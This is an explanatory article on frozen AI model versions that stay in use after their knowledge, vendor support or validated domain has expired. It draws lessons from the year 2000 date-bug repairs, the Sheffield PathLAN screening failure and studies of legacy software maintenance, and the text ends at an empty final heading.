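# Frozen AI model versions that stay in use after their assumptions expire

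## What a frozen model is and how its assumptions expire

A frozen model version is a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model whose parameters stay fixed while it is in use. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are frozen, as is most of the AI in medical devices. Organisations build these versions into software, services and equipment, and often keep using them after the facts have changed, after the vendor has ended support, or in circumstances that nobody tested.

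### From training to a fixed file

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that runs them. A large language model, which produces text by predicting one fragment after another, has billions of parameters. Training starts from arbitrary values, runs the model on examples from an enormous body of text, and repeatedly adjusts each number slightly to bring the output closer to the example. Whatever the model can recall about the world is stored in the final values, and there is no separate table of facts that someone could open and correct.

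After training, the developer stops changing the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations with users do not change the weights. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or quotes an uploaded file, the surrounding software has included that text in the model's input along with the question. To improve the model, the developer separately trains, tests and releases a new set of weights.

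One technical reason developers don't simply add new facts to a released model is that further training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it remains just as inevitable in modern language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that careless updates could also erase a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is stored in the same weights.

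The other reason is testing, since a test result describes only the file tested. *In-Cell Learning*, a 2026 paper, proposes a way to update weights within limits an outsider can check. It identifies a need for this among operators whose acceptance tests apply to only one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and in devices that must be able to return exactly to an earlier state. For them, certifying the model again is a much bigger burden than the computing.

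Medical regulation shows the same preference. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. In December 2024 the trade publication Healthcare Dive still described the AI devices on the market as locked. The FDA now lets manufacturers propose certain later changes in advance, under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

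### Snapshots and aliases

Customers of a model vendor choose a model by naming either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a specific dated version, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that the vendor can redirect to a newer version. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, lists the alias gpt-4o as pointing to that August 2024 snapshot. The customer who opened the thread wanted to know when the alias had started pointing to it.

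Some aliases move often. OpenAI changed the snapshot behind the name chat-latest on 24 November, promised to keep changing it regularly, and recommends the named GPT-6.2 models for production use (*Changelog*, 2026). Google replaces the model behind its "latest" names with every release and gives two weeks' notice by email. Other aliases have lagged behind the newest snapshot, such as the one discussed in another OpenAI forum thread, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

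A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a snapshot dated 29 September 2025, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot whose weights the company will never update, because the naming convention changed between the two releases. Anthropic also warns that the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and picks each next word can change even when a snapshot's weights don't, which can cause small differences in behaviour. A version on a vendor's servers is therefore slightly less fixed than the same weights on one's own disk.

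An organisation that uses an alias depends on a series of frozen versions and moves from one to the next on dates the vendor sets. Consecutive versions can differ greatly. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier work that found large differences in behaviour between two versions of ChatGPT's model released three months apart in 2023 under one name.

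### Three kinds of dependence

Most organisations use a model by sending requests over the internet to a vendor, which runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer. The customer never holds the weights. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compares this with an ordinary software library, which a programmer can copy and keep for as long as it runs. Customers cannot do this with a hosted model, and once the vendor retires it, every request fails.

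An organisation can instead run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use without the vendor. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six of these models, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The oldest, a version of Meta's Llama 2, has a training cutoff of September 2022, and the newest have cutoffs of June 2024. The researchers could run the Llama model years after its release because nobody could switch it off, but for the same reason nobody will send its users a correction.

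The remaining kind of dependence arises when a model comes inside a purchased product, such as a hospital scanner or a company's software package. The manufacturer chooses the model, and the buyer may never learn which version it is. Even a manufacturer that wants to replace the model may be unable to do so quickly. Under the rules that the FDA described in 2019, a change that significantly affects a medical device's performance or safety requires a new submission to the agency.

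Any of these arrangements can eventually become a legacy system, which is old software or equipment that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change.

### Expired assumptions

An expired assumption is a condition that was true or harmless when someone built a system and no longer is. The idea is older than modern AI. Meir Lehman studied the ageing of large programs from the late 1960s. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, observe that programmers' assumptions become properties of the program, although the specification does not mention them and usually nobody writes them down. Their examples include the use of two digits for the year, which caused the year 2000 problem, and control software for a particle accelerator that ignored the moon's gravity. In their view, the number of such assumptions is unlimited, so no amount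 of care removes the risk, but recording assumptions and reviewing them regularly reduces it.

Lehman also separated programs by what makes them acceptable. An S-type program, such as a routine for sorting a list, only has to satisfy a formal specification. An E-type program, such as a payroll system, is part of some human activity and becomes steadily less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. An AI model used in an office or a clinic is E-type, but it cannot adapt because its parameters are fixed.

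A frozen model's assumptions can expire in three ways, the first of which is that facts change. A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. The cutoff is not sharp, and Anthropic publishes two dates per model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data runs to July 2025, but the knowledge is most reliable only to January 2025. Every model is released after its cutoff, which does no harm until a fact that the task relies on changes. From then on, the model's answers rest on an expired assumption.

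Vendor support can also end. Deprecation is the vendor's announcement, while a model still works, that it will withdraw the model. Shutdown is the date the vendor's service stops answering requests for it. Kim records 60 days between the two for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with shutdown on 20 April 2026. Downloaded models and devices have no such shutdown date, and their support ends when fixes stop coming.

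The third assumption that can expire is that a model is working within its validated domain, which is the population, task and conditions in which someone tested it and found it fit for use. An organisation can take a model outside that domain by giving it new work. The FDA gives the example of a manufacturer extending software intended for adults to children. Even if the organisation changes nothing, the model can be affected by drift, which is a change over time in the data it receives or in the relation between that data and the right answer. The model may still be right in either case, but the old test results are no longer evidence that it is.

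These expiries have separate causes. A model's knowledge stops when data collection ends, its support stops when the vendor makes a commercial decision to end it, and whether it stays within its validated domain depends on customers and on events. So a model can be supported but out of date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Opus 3, with data to August 2023, beside Claude Fable 5, with data to January 2026. A model can also be unsupported but accurate. If someone had set up Llama 2 to tell letters written in English from letters written in Spanish, it would work as well today as it did then, because neither language has changed enough to matter. A diagnostic model for adults can be current and supported but outside its validated domain if a clinic tries it on children in the model's first week of use.

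The dates tend to cluster because vendors mostly retire their older models. For a customer of a hosted service, shutdown also ends the other two problems, because the model no longer gives any answers.

### Frozen, old, obsolete, drifting

In everyday speech, people use "frozen", "old", "obsolete" and "drifting" interchangeably to describe models. A frozen model has parameters that no longer change, while an old model is one that was made long ago. An obsolete model is a poor fit for what its users now need, so the same version can be obsolete for one user and adequate for another. "Drifting" is the loosest of the four terms, because people apply it to the model when the data or the right answer is changing.

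Almost none of a frozen chess engine's assumptions expire as it ages, because the rules of chess don't change. An engine from 2006 plays as well as it did then, which is well enough to beat nearly every human. It is obsolete for almost no one except grandmasters who want to prepare with the strongest analysis available.

A spam filter can become less accurate within months. Spammers notice which messages get through and reword the rest, so the filter itself causes some of the drift that defeats it. Lehman had described this loop by 1980. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of his 1980 paper, says that an E-type program "has become a part of the world it models".

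A chatbot with a fixed model and live web search is the hardest of these cases, because its weights are frozen but its information is not. Chen and colleagues do not count models that search the web as frozen, which suits their purpose of comparing like with like over time. An organisation that wants to know what can expire still has to consider the weights, because search fixes only part of the knowledge problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that a model's answer when asked the year comes from the later stages of training, and that a line in the prompt (the text sent to the model with each request) easily shifts it. The year implied by the model's choice of verb tense comes from pre-training, the first long pass over bulk text. It closely matches the year in which that text ends, and neither prompting nor further training changes it much. A chatbot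 may therefore give today's date correctly but still treat last year's events as yet to come.

User complaints are weak evidence of any of this. Chen and colleagues examined 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, call a tie, or reject both. They kept only pairs of unchanged models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes. The visitors had become harder to please, including those who came back over several months, though the site identifies voters by network address and so tracks individuals only approximately. Users can therefore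 come to see a frozen version as obsolete even when its facts, vendor and validated domain are all in order.

### An invented example: sorting insurance claims

Suppose a small American insurer uses a vendor's hosted model to sort incoming claims. The model reads each claim and sends it to quick payment, to a human adjuster or to the fraud team. The insurer has specified an exact snapshot of it, so the version never changes.

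| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The model's reliable knowledge ends | None yet |
| November 2025 | The insurer tests the snapshot on 4,000 past claims, all for cars and homes | Sets the validated domain |
| January 2026 | The assistant goes into service | Every assumption holds |
| 1 March 2026 | A state law passed in February changes when a damaged car counts as a write-off | Knowledge expires |
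| 1 June 2026 | The insurer takes over another firm's farm policies and sends those claims through the assistant | Validated domain expires |
| 14 August 2026 | The vendor announces the model's deprecation | None; the model still answers |
| 13 October 2026 | Shutdown | Vendor support expires; every request fails |

From March, the assistant still applies the old threshold, so it sends some written-off cars to quick payment. Nobody gets an alert because this is a silent failure, one that produces a plausible output instead of an error. From June, the assistant fits barns and tractors into categories designed for houses and cars. It may do this well, but nobody at the insurer has measured it.

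The October expiry is the only one with a published date and the only one likely to produce a visible error. Whether it does depends on the insurer's own code. If that code sends every failed request to the adjusters' queue, staff would see more work in the autumn but no error message. Kim found silent failures of this general sort in 14 of 180 confirmed moves away from retired models.

If the insurer ran downloaded weights, the last two rows of the table would disappear. The first two assumptions would still expire, but no deadline would prompt anyone to check them. If the insurer bought a claims package, it might not hear of any of these dates, but regulators may still hold it responsible. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance expects insurers to govern AI from design to retirement, whether they or a third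 party built it. It also expects them to assess their predictive models for drift and keep an inventory of those models. An inventory generally records which systems and model versions are in use, where, for what purpose and who is responsible for them.

Remediation means finding, repairing, testing or replacing systems that rest on an expired assumption, and each expiry here needs a different part of that work. The insurer could handle the March law by adding the new threshold to the prompt. It needs a new test for the farm claims, which adjusters should handle until the results are in. The shutdown forces it to move to another snapshot, which it has to check for regressions, meaning cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. The new snapshot may not fix the other problems. If its training data ends in January 2026, it will also have the old write-off threshold.

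## The year 2000 repair effort

Lehman and Ramil's example, the two-digit year, caused the year 2000 problem, also known as the millennium bug or Y2K. Programs all over the world relied on two-digit years, and everyone could see when that assumption would expire. From about 1995 to 1999, organisations searched for those programs and repaired them, in one of the largest repair jobs in the history of computing.

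### Why programmers used two digits

In the 1960s programmers normally recorded the year 1967 as 67. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, considers this a sensible decision for its time. Thomas is a British software engineer who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K services in the 1990s. Organisations often kept data on punched cards with only 80 columns, and computer storage was very expensive. A date with a two-digit year took six columns, and the century would have taken two more. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve in the 1990s, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself, that he had been proud of the space he saved, and that it had never occurred to him that they would last more than a few years.

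Programmers kept writing years with two digits after storage was no longer scarce, partly because new programs had to exchange dates with old ones. Most also still didn't expect their programs to be running in 2000.

Two-digit years work within a single century, because 67 is less than 71 just as 1967 is less than 1971. They cause errors when a program compares dates on both sides of 2000. In 1998, a program checking a bank card valid until 2000 compared the expiry year, 00, with the current year, 98, and rejected the card as expired. Sorting failed for the same reason. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11pm news from New Year's Eve because 99 is greater than 00, so the old bulletin counted as the latest.

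To find someone's age, a program subtracts the year of birth from the current year. In 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota received an invitation to join an infant class, because her birth year was recorded as "88" and 92 minus 88 is 4. After the rollover, the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera took the year to be 1900 and treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old, which cost the parents a family subsidy.

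### Related faults

The same search found several other date faults. The clock chip in many personal computers updated only the last two digits of the year, while a separate memory location held the century, normally set to 19. The operating system DOS accepted only dates from 1980 to 2099. When a PC with such a chip restarted in January 2000 and supplied the year 1900, DOS reset the date to 1980. New files then carried 1980 dates, so they appeared first in any list ordered by date, and later processing could miss them. Often the owner could fix the fault by setting the date once by hand. However, one widely used version of the start-up software accepted only the years 1994 to 1999, and the owner had to replace that software or the whole computer.

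Industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery, building systems and safety shutdowns, also mostly used two-digit years. They were harder to check because their operating systems were usually proprietary and their programs often undocumented. A backup controller offered no protection because it had the same design and would fail at the same moment. The fault was fairly rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 controllers and found that about 83 used dates, and about three of those (4%) had a problem.

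Leap years also caused errors. A year divisible by 100 is not a leap year unless it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 had a 29 February. Programmers who knew only the first half of that rule treated 2000 as an ordinary year. A related error stopped an aluminium plant at the end of 1996. Its controllers subtracted the number of days already counted from 366, and on the last day of that leap year the result was 0, which the program could not accept. The shutdown damaged equipment and delayed production.

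Some programmers had also used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, because it sorted to the end and seemed far away. Those programs could fail in 1999, when 99 became the current year.

### The five phases

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, gave agencies a common plan. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) describes the problem as technically simple and difficult only in its size. Many government systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented, with up to millions of lines of code in each program. The plan has five phases:

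1. Awareness: managers learn what the problem could do to the organisation, appoint someone to run the programme and agree on a strategy.
2. Assessment: staff draw up an inventory of systems, work out which ones the organisation cannot do without, and rank them by importance and by the date each would fail. They also begin contingency plans.
3. Renovation: programmers convert, replace or retire each system. Because neighbouring systems will not be ready at the same time, they also write "bridges", small programs that translate dates between a repaired system and an unrepaired one.
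4. Validation: testers check each repaired part, then parts together, then the whole system with real operating data. They look for errors that the repair introduced as well as for date faults.
5. Implementation: the organisation puts the repaired systems back into service, if necessary running old and new side by side for a while.

GAO expected validation to take more than a year and possibly more than half of the programme's resources, because an agency had to test each program and then test how dozens of converted computers, databases and interfaces worked together. Agencies sometimes had to run these combined tests on separate machines because they could not stop the live system. GAO warned that formal testing generally finds 80 to 90% of software errors and that users discover the rest in operation, so it wanted acceptance tests finished by autumn 1999.

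Agencies were already late when the guide appeared. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 major departments and agencies had completed assessment, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost. Renovation was due to finish by mid-1998. The agencies later caught up. By the government's own count, reported in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the share of critical systems that could handle the new dates rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999.

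### Three ways to repair a date

Suppose a shop sells a washing machine in 1998 with a warranty until 2001. Its program stores the years as 98 and 01, so it calculates that the warranty ended before the sale.

In four-digit expansion, programmers lengthen the year field and convert every stored record, so that 98 becomes 1998 and 01 becomes 2001. They then change every program, report and screen that reads the field, and agree on the new format with suppliers and customers who exchange the data. Thomas considers this the best repair because it leaves no ambiguity. However, it was expensive and could affect many connected systems at once.

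Windowing leaves the data unchanged. The programmers pick a pivot year and insert a rule wherever the program calculates with dates. A common rule read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The warranty now runs from 1998 to 2001, and the program accepts it. This was cheaper and easier to test, but programmers could miss one of the many places that needed the rule. Connected systems also had to use the same pivot. If a shop's pivot is 20 and its insurer's is 30, the shop's system reads 25 as 1925 and the insurer's reads it as 2025.

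A window always covers a hundred years, so it misreads dates before and after that span. The rule above covers 1920 to 2019. It reads a customer's birth year of 15 as 2015, which is wrong for anyone born in 1915, and it misreads any date from 2020 onward. The table shows how the rule handles the dates for the washing machine and for a second one, sold in 2018 with a warranty until 2021.

| Repair | Sold 1998, covered to 2001 | Sold 2018, covered to 2021 |
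|---|---|---|
| None | 98 to 01: rejected | 18 to 21: accepted |
| Four-digit expansion | 1998 to 2001: accepted | 2018 to 2021: accepted |
| Windowing, 00 to 19 | 1998 to 2001: accepted | 2018 to 1921: rejected |

For the second machine, the windowed program does worse than the unrepaired one. The fault also appears before the window ends. If the shop gives three-year warranties, the first wrong answer comes in January 2017, when a new warranty first runs into 2020. Some programmers avoided a fixed end date by using a sliding window, which moves with the current year.

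The third option was to buy or build a new system. Suppliers and consultants often recommended it, and Thomas notes that it earned them more. Most companies added new features at the same time, which complicated the projects. Many ran up against the deadline and cut testing short. After one such replacement, an Australian utility could no longer issue accurate bills, ran out of money and needed a rescue by the state government. Thomas was an expert witness in the court case that followed.

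### When the windows closed

Windowing was the popular choice. O'Gara (2020) cites a *New Scientist* estimate that 80% of the computers fixed in 1999 had this quick repair, and quotes the media scholar Dylan Mulvin calling it "the worst of all possible solutions". *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, had already warned of trouble as pivot years approached.

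Some of the trouble left by the year 2000 repairs came on 1 January 2020. Thousands of cash registers made by the Polish firm Novitus could not print receipts because of a clock fault, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted in *The Pull of the Present* (2020). The wrestling game WWE 2K20 stopped working at midnight, and its developer issued a fix within a day. The makers of Splunk, a program companies use to look for errors in their computer systems, had found a similar fault in November 2019 and repaired it the same week, according to Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020).

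The best-known failure blamed on an old Y2K repair probably had a different cause. New York's parking meters stopped taking cards at the start of January 2020, and many news stories blamed such a repair. Sophos, a computer security company, doubts that explanation in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* (2020), and Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) cites a *New York Times* report that the operator had failed to update an anti-fraud setting. That setting also contained an expired date that had been forgotten, but the date had nothing to do with the change of century. Nobody has a full count of the remaining date windows, which will close in different years because programmers chose different pivot years.

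### What testing caught and what still failed

Testers usually moved a system's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and watched what happened. When the car maker Chrysler did this at a Michigan assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the clocks that recorded working hours failed, so the company could not have paid its staff. The British Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. At London's Millennium Dome, so many errors appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. Thomas got the Dome story from the head of its Y2K project, but some of his other examples, such as a Swedish nuclear reactor that shut down during a test, come from a web page of collected reports and deserve less weight.

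The repairs did not prevent every failure. Four days before the new year, card machines in thousands of British shops rejected valid cards because the machines checked dates four working days ahead. On the night of the rollover, the US military lost the data from a satellite intelligence system. GAO records that the ground station was back in full operation on 3 January, and Thomas attributes the fault to a botched repair. Wind-shear alarms, which warn pilots of sudden changes in wind, failed at eight American sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather.

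Repairs caused some of the errors. The telephone company Ameritech updated its directory software for 2000 and introduced so many mistakes into Milwaukee's government listings that it had to reprint them. The Senate committee included this example in its list of incidents, which it compiled from sources it considered reliable but did not verify individually. The committee also thought nobody would ever know the full extent of the problems, since companies and countries had no reason to report faults they could quietly fix. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there.

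### PathLAN

The most serious documented failure was a silent one in PathLAN, a laboratory computer system at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. The hospital's immunology department screened pregnant women from nine hospitals for the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, using software that staff had written themselves in 1988. *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, by Nick Chozos, reconstructs what happened from the official inquiry report.

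The program took the risk for a woman of the mother's age on the expected date of birth and adjusted it according to substances in her blood. For example, if a woman's age gives her a risk of 1 in 400, and her blood results are twice as common in affected pregnancies as in unaffected ones, her final risk is about 1 in 200. Most centres treat a risk above a cut-off between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300 as high, and offer amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the foetus that causes a miscarriage in about 1 in 200 cases. From January 2000 PathLAN calculated ages wrongly, which made the final risks wrong, and older women were classed as low risk.

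A laboratory staff member tested the system for Y2K faults on 4 January. About two weeks later, a senior nurse at another hospital noticed she was receiving fewer high-risk results than usual. She telephoned the laboratory, then reported the specific case of an older woman whose risk was unrealistically low. The scientist who took the report asked the colleague who had done the Y2K test. He assured her there was no problem, and the scientist did not enter the report in the book for abnormal results. The nurse began monitoring her own results and called again in April, when she received the same assurance.

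By then a midwife at a third hospital was also worried. She rang twice in early May without result. On 17 May she reached the head of the department and told him that she had seen no high-risk results for five weeks, when she would expect five to ten a week. She also put her concerns in a letter. A manager had asked for an audit of the results a month earlier, but the person responsible had not thought it urgent. When he produced a figure, he left it on the department head's desk as a note reading "1.7%", and the head apparently did not realise what it was.

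Also on 17 May, staff in the hospital's own antenatal clinic asked the laboratory to correct two mothers' dates of birth. The scientist typed in the new dates and saw that the calculated risk did not change. A week later, one of the people who originally wrote the software, who now worked elsewhere, logged in. He found and removed the fault in 37 minutes.

The laboratory had wrongly told 158 of the roughly 4,000 women tested in those months that they were at low risk. Herbert's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (2000) reports that one woman's risk changed from 1 in 570 to 1 in 150, at a stage of pregnancy when amniocentesis was more dangerous. Chozos gives two births of children with Down's syndrome and two late abortions, but The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* gives four births and two abortions. The inquiry concluded that years of success had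 produced "a degree of overconfidence" in the software, so staff explained the warning signs away, for example by saying that the laboratory was seeing a different mixture of women.

The fault was hard to catch because the program never stopped or displayed an error. Nearly every individual result looked normal, so the fault showed mainly in the overall rate of high-risk results. The people who noticed that rate worked at other hospitals, and the laboratory discounted them because of the passed test.

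### Was the danger overstated?

Because the new year passed quietly, many people concluded that Y2K had been a myth or a scam. Some forecasts had been extreme. The Independent had quoted a prediction that half of companies would miss the deadline and a tenth would go out of business. According to HSJ's *Year 2000 and Healthcare Computing*, a British professor of general practice had said publicly that the bug might lead to as many as 1,500 deaths in the health service. Official expectations were much calmer by the end. In November 1999, the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* rated the risk of major failures in Britain's key infrastructure as low.

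The experts were most clearly wrong about chips embedded in equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999 they projected that 2 to 3% would fail. Testing at the end of 1999 found a rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Even then, "failure" in a power or telephone network often meant that a control system recorded the wrong information while the service continued (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). But the centre, which coordinated national efforts under UN auspices, thinks that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repair.

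Thomas gives five reasons for the mild outcome. Organisations had corrected a huge number of faults beforehand. Those that started late benefited from tools and corrected products that others had already paid for. The big companies at the centre of the main supply chains had made the work a priority, so failures did not spread from one firm to the next. Systems also depended on each other less tightly than people had feared. Finally, he concedes that the threat was somewhat exaggerated by suppliers with something to sell, headline writers, religious groups expecting the apocalypse, and campaigners trying to get managers to act.

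Critics replied that the countries that spent the most could have done less, since the consequences seemed about the same in countries that had spent far less. The centre answered that poorer countries had fewer computers to repair, and that the price of repairing a line of code had collapsed by the time they began. The Senate committee, which admitted it was surprised by how few problems occurred abroad, added that multinational companies had repaired their foreign sites and that many operators had switched to manual working for the night. It believed that most of the fixes abroad consisted of setting the computer's clock back to an earlier year, which only postpones the fault.

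These replies weaken the comparison considerably, because the countries were not independent of one another. But the people who made them had a stake in the answer, since Thomas had sold Y2K services, and the committee and the centre were judging campaigns they had taken part in. The committee's verdict that the effort was justified is also based on what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, when the danger looked too serious to risk doing less. Someone can accept that verdict and still think, with hindsight, that much of the work on embedded chips was unnecessary.

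Better evidence comes from cases where some users of a system installed a repair and others did not. After the rollover, 872 senders submitted at least 50,475 claims to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, with treatment dates in 1900 or 2099. Officials traced most of them to clinics and other providers that had not upgraded. Shops that had not installed a free update to their card-payment software charged customers more than once for the same purchase. In both cases the unrepaired software failed, which led to wrong records and delayed or duplicated payments.

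The critics' argument is strongest when applied to timing. The centre itself found that starting late was cheaper and made no visible difference to the outcome. But late starters could do this only because the countries most dependent on computers had started early, located the faults and paid for the first tools.

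## Why organisations keep old versions in service

Many programs written in the 1960s to store years as two digits were still running in 1999 because nobody had found a good enough reason to replace them. Researchers have studied why organisations keep old systems since the 1970s, and much of what they found also applies to old AI models.

### What the maintenance studies found

*Characteristics of application software maintenance* (Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, 1978) reports on a questionnaire sent to 120 organisations, 69 of which replied. The replies confirmed that maintaining existing programs took a large share of programming resources. Rough estimates at the time had put that share as high as 75 or 80%. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) cites later estimates that maintenance makes up 50 to 90% of a program's total cost.

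The managers who replied attributed 60.3% of maintenance work to improvements and additions, 17.4% to correcting errors and 18.2% to adapting programs to changes in their surroundings. Textbooks often confuse these figures with those from a survey of 487 organisations that Lientz and Swanson published in 1980. DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* gives the 1980 shares as over 50% for improvements, slightly more than 20% for corrections and slightly less than 25% for adaptation. Both sets are managers' estimates. Researchers who later examined changes to Linux, the GCC compiler and a commercial real-time product got different proportions, and suspected that some managers had answered inaccurately.

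If the estimates are roughly right, only about a fifth of the upkeep budget pays for the kind of work that repairs an expired assumption. The same programmers also handle users' requests for new features, which usually take priority. Lientz and Swanson's *Problems in application software maintenance* also reports that the 487 organisations had more trouble with product quality and programmer effectiveness in their older and larger systems.

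Lehman approached the subject through the history of individual programs. He began in 1968 with IBM's programming process, and eventually formulated eight laws about E-type programs. Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, list them with the year of each:

| Law | Year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | 1974 | Users find a program less and less satisfactory unless someone keeps adapting it |
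| Increasing complexity | 1974 | Changes make a program more complex unless someone works to simplify it |
| Self-regulation | 1974 | Measurements of successive releases follow a regular statistical pattern |
| Organisational stability | 1980 | The average rate of work on a program stays constant over its life |
| Conservation of familiarity | 1980 | Releases grow by a constant average amount, because people can absorb only so much change |
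| Continuing growth | 1980 | A program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users |
| Declining quality | 1996 | Quality appears to fall unless someone adapts the program to its changing surroundings |
| Feedback | 1996 | Development is a system of feedback loops at many levels |

The evidence for Lehman's laws of software evolution is uneven. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, Lehman admitted that he had studied about five systems, with some twenty data points at best, and that intuition had played a part in his choice of the word "laws". Neamtiu and colleagues tested all eight laws on 705 releases of nine open-source programs. Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. The researchers chose only actively maintained programs, so their test cannot show how fast a program declines when nobody maintains it.

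Lehman argues that as the world changes, more and more of a program's built-in assumptions become false. The owner of a frozen model can respond only by changing the prompt, the search tools and the code around the model.

Rickard's *Laws of Software Evolution* quotes the 1980 wording of the first law, in which a program's decay continues until someone judges it more cost-effective to replace the system. The laws therefore don't imply that an organisation should replace an old program at once. The replacement date depends on who is judging and which costs they count.

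David Parnas's *Software Aging* (1994) distinguishes two ways in which programs age. The first is "lack of movement". A program Parnas wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. The second is "ignorant surgery", in which people who don't understand a program's design keep changing it, until neither they nor the original designers understand the result. Parnas blamed deadlines for much of this, since documentation and careful design don't speed up the next release.

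People can keep editing a frozen model's prompt without understanding it, even though the weights stay fixed. After two years, the prompt may contain a dozen extra instructions from people who have since left, each added for an odd case that nobody recorded. Its current owners may be reluctant to change it, and even more reluctant to try it on a different model.

### Old federal systems

The US government has some of the best-documented legacy systems. It spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025). That share is only limited evidence of neglect, because it covers modern systems as well as old ones and any organisation with a lot of software has to pay to run it.

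In 2019 GAO chose the ten critical systems most in need of modernisation, which were about 14 to 50 years old. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of them, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense, MeriTalk reported. The other seven were by then 23 to 59 years old and cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to operate, according to FedScoop.

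GAO published a second list, of 11 systems, in July 2025. Eight of them use old programming languages such as COBOL, which dates from 1959, and seven have known security weaknesses. Agencies had complete modernisation plans for three of the 11 and no plan for two. Kevin Walsh, who led the work, attributed the delays to the size and importance of the systems and to shortages of money and expertise. Delay worsens the shortage of expertise because the people who know the old systems retire.

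In 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the Legacy IT Reduction Act, which would make agencies list their legacy technology and plan its modernisation (FedScoop, 2026). GAO had been asking for something similar since 2016, when the White House budget office drafted guidance on legacy systems that it never finalised.

### Deprecated functions

Programmers ignore warnings on a smaller scale too. Most programs call functions from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other people maintain. Like AI vendors, the maintainers announce that a function is deprecated before they withdraw it, and programmers are supposed to replace it in the meantime.

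In *How Do Developers React to API Deprecation?*, Robbes, Lungu and Röthlisberger (2012) studied 577 deprecated methods and 186 deprecated classes across 2,601 systems written in the programming language Smalltalk. They looked in detail at the deprecations that had caused at least one other project to change its code. For a typical one of these, only 20% of the affected projects ever removed the old method or class. The first project reacted after a median of two weeks, but for a quarter of the deprecations it took 84 days or more.

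Many of the projects that did nothing were abandoned or nearly so. Excluding those raised the typical share to 40%, and also excluding projects that kept adding new uses of the old function raised it to 66%. The 66% figure is less reassuring than it seems, because some of the excluded projects had probably decided to stay on an old version, which is the behaviour this section examines.

A later study covered 297,254 Java projects that used 50 popular libraries. Deprecation affected 9,317 of the projects, in 165,216 places in their code. Programmers left 88% of those places unchanged and adopted the library's recommended replacement in only 36 places. The automatic count may have missed some repairs, since the researchers found a higher rate (3%) when they checked a sample of 380 places by hand, but 76% of the old calls in that sample were still unchanged.

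The researchers also surveyed 79 developers, and 69% said they always made the recommended replacement. The code contradicted this so clearly that the researchers suspected developers of giving the answer that sounded responsible. The main reasons developers gave for not making the replacement were that they had no suitable alternative, that the change cost too much, and that the library released new versions too rarely to make it urgent.

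These programmers could ignore the warning without immediate consequences because they could keep using the old version of the library. Customers of a hosted model can't keep using an old version after the provider shuts it down.

### The argument for leaving it alone

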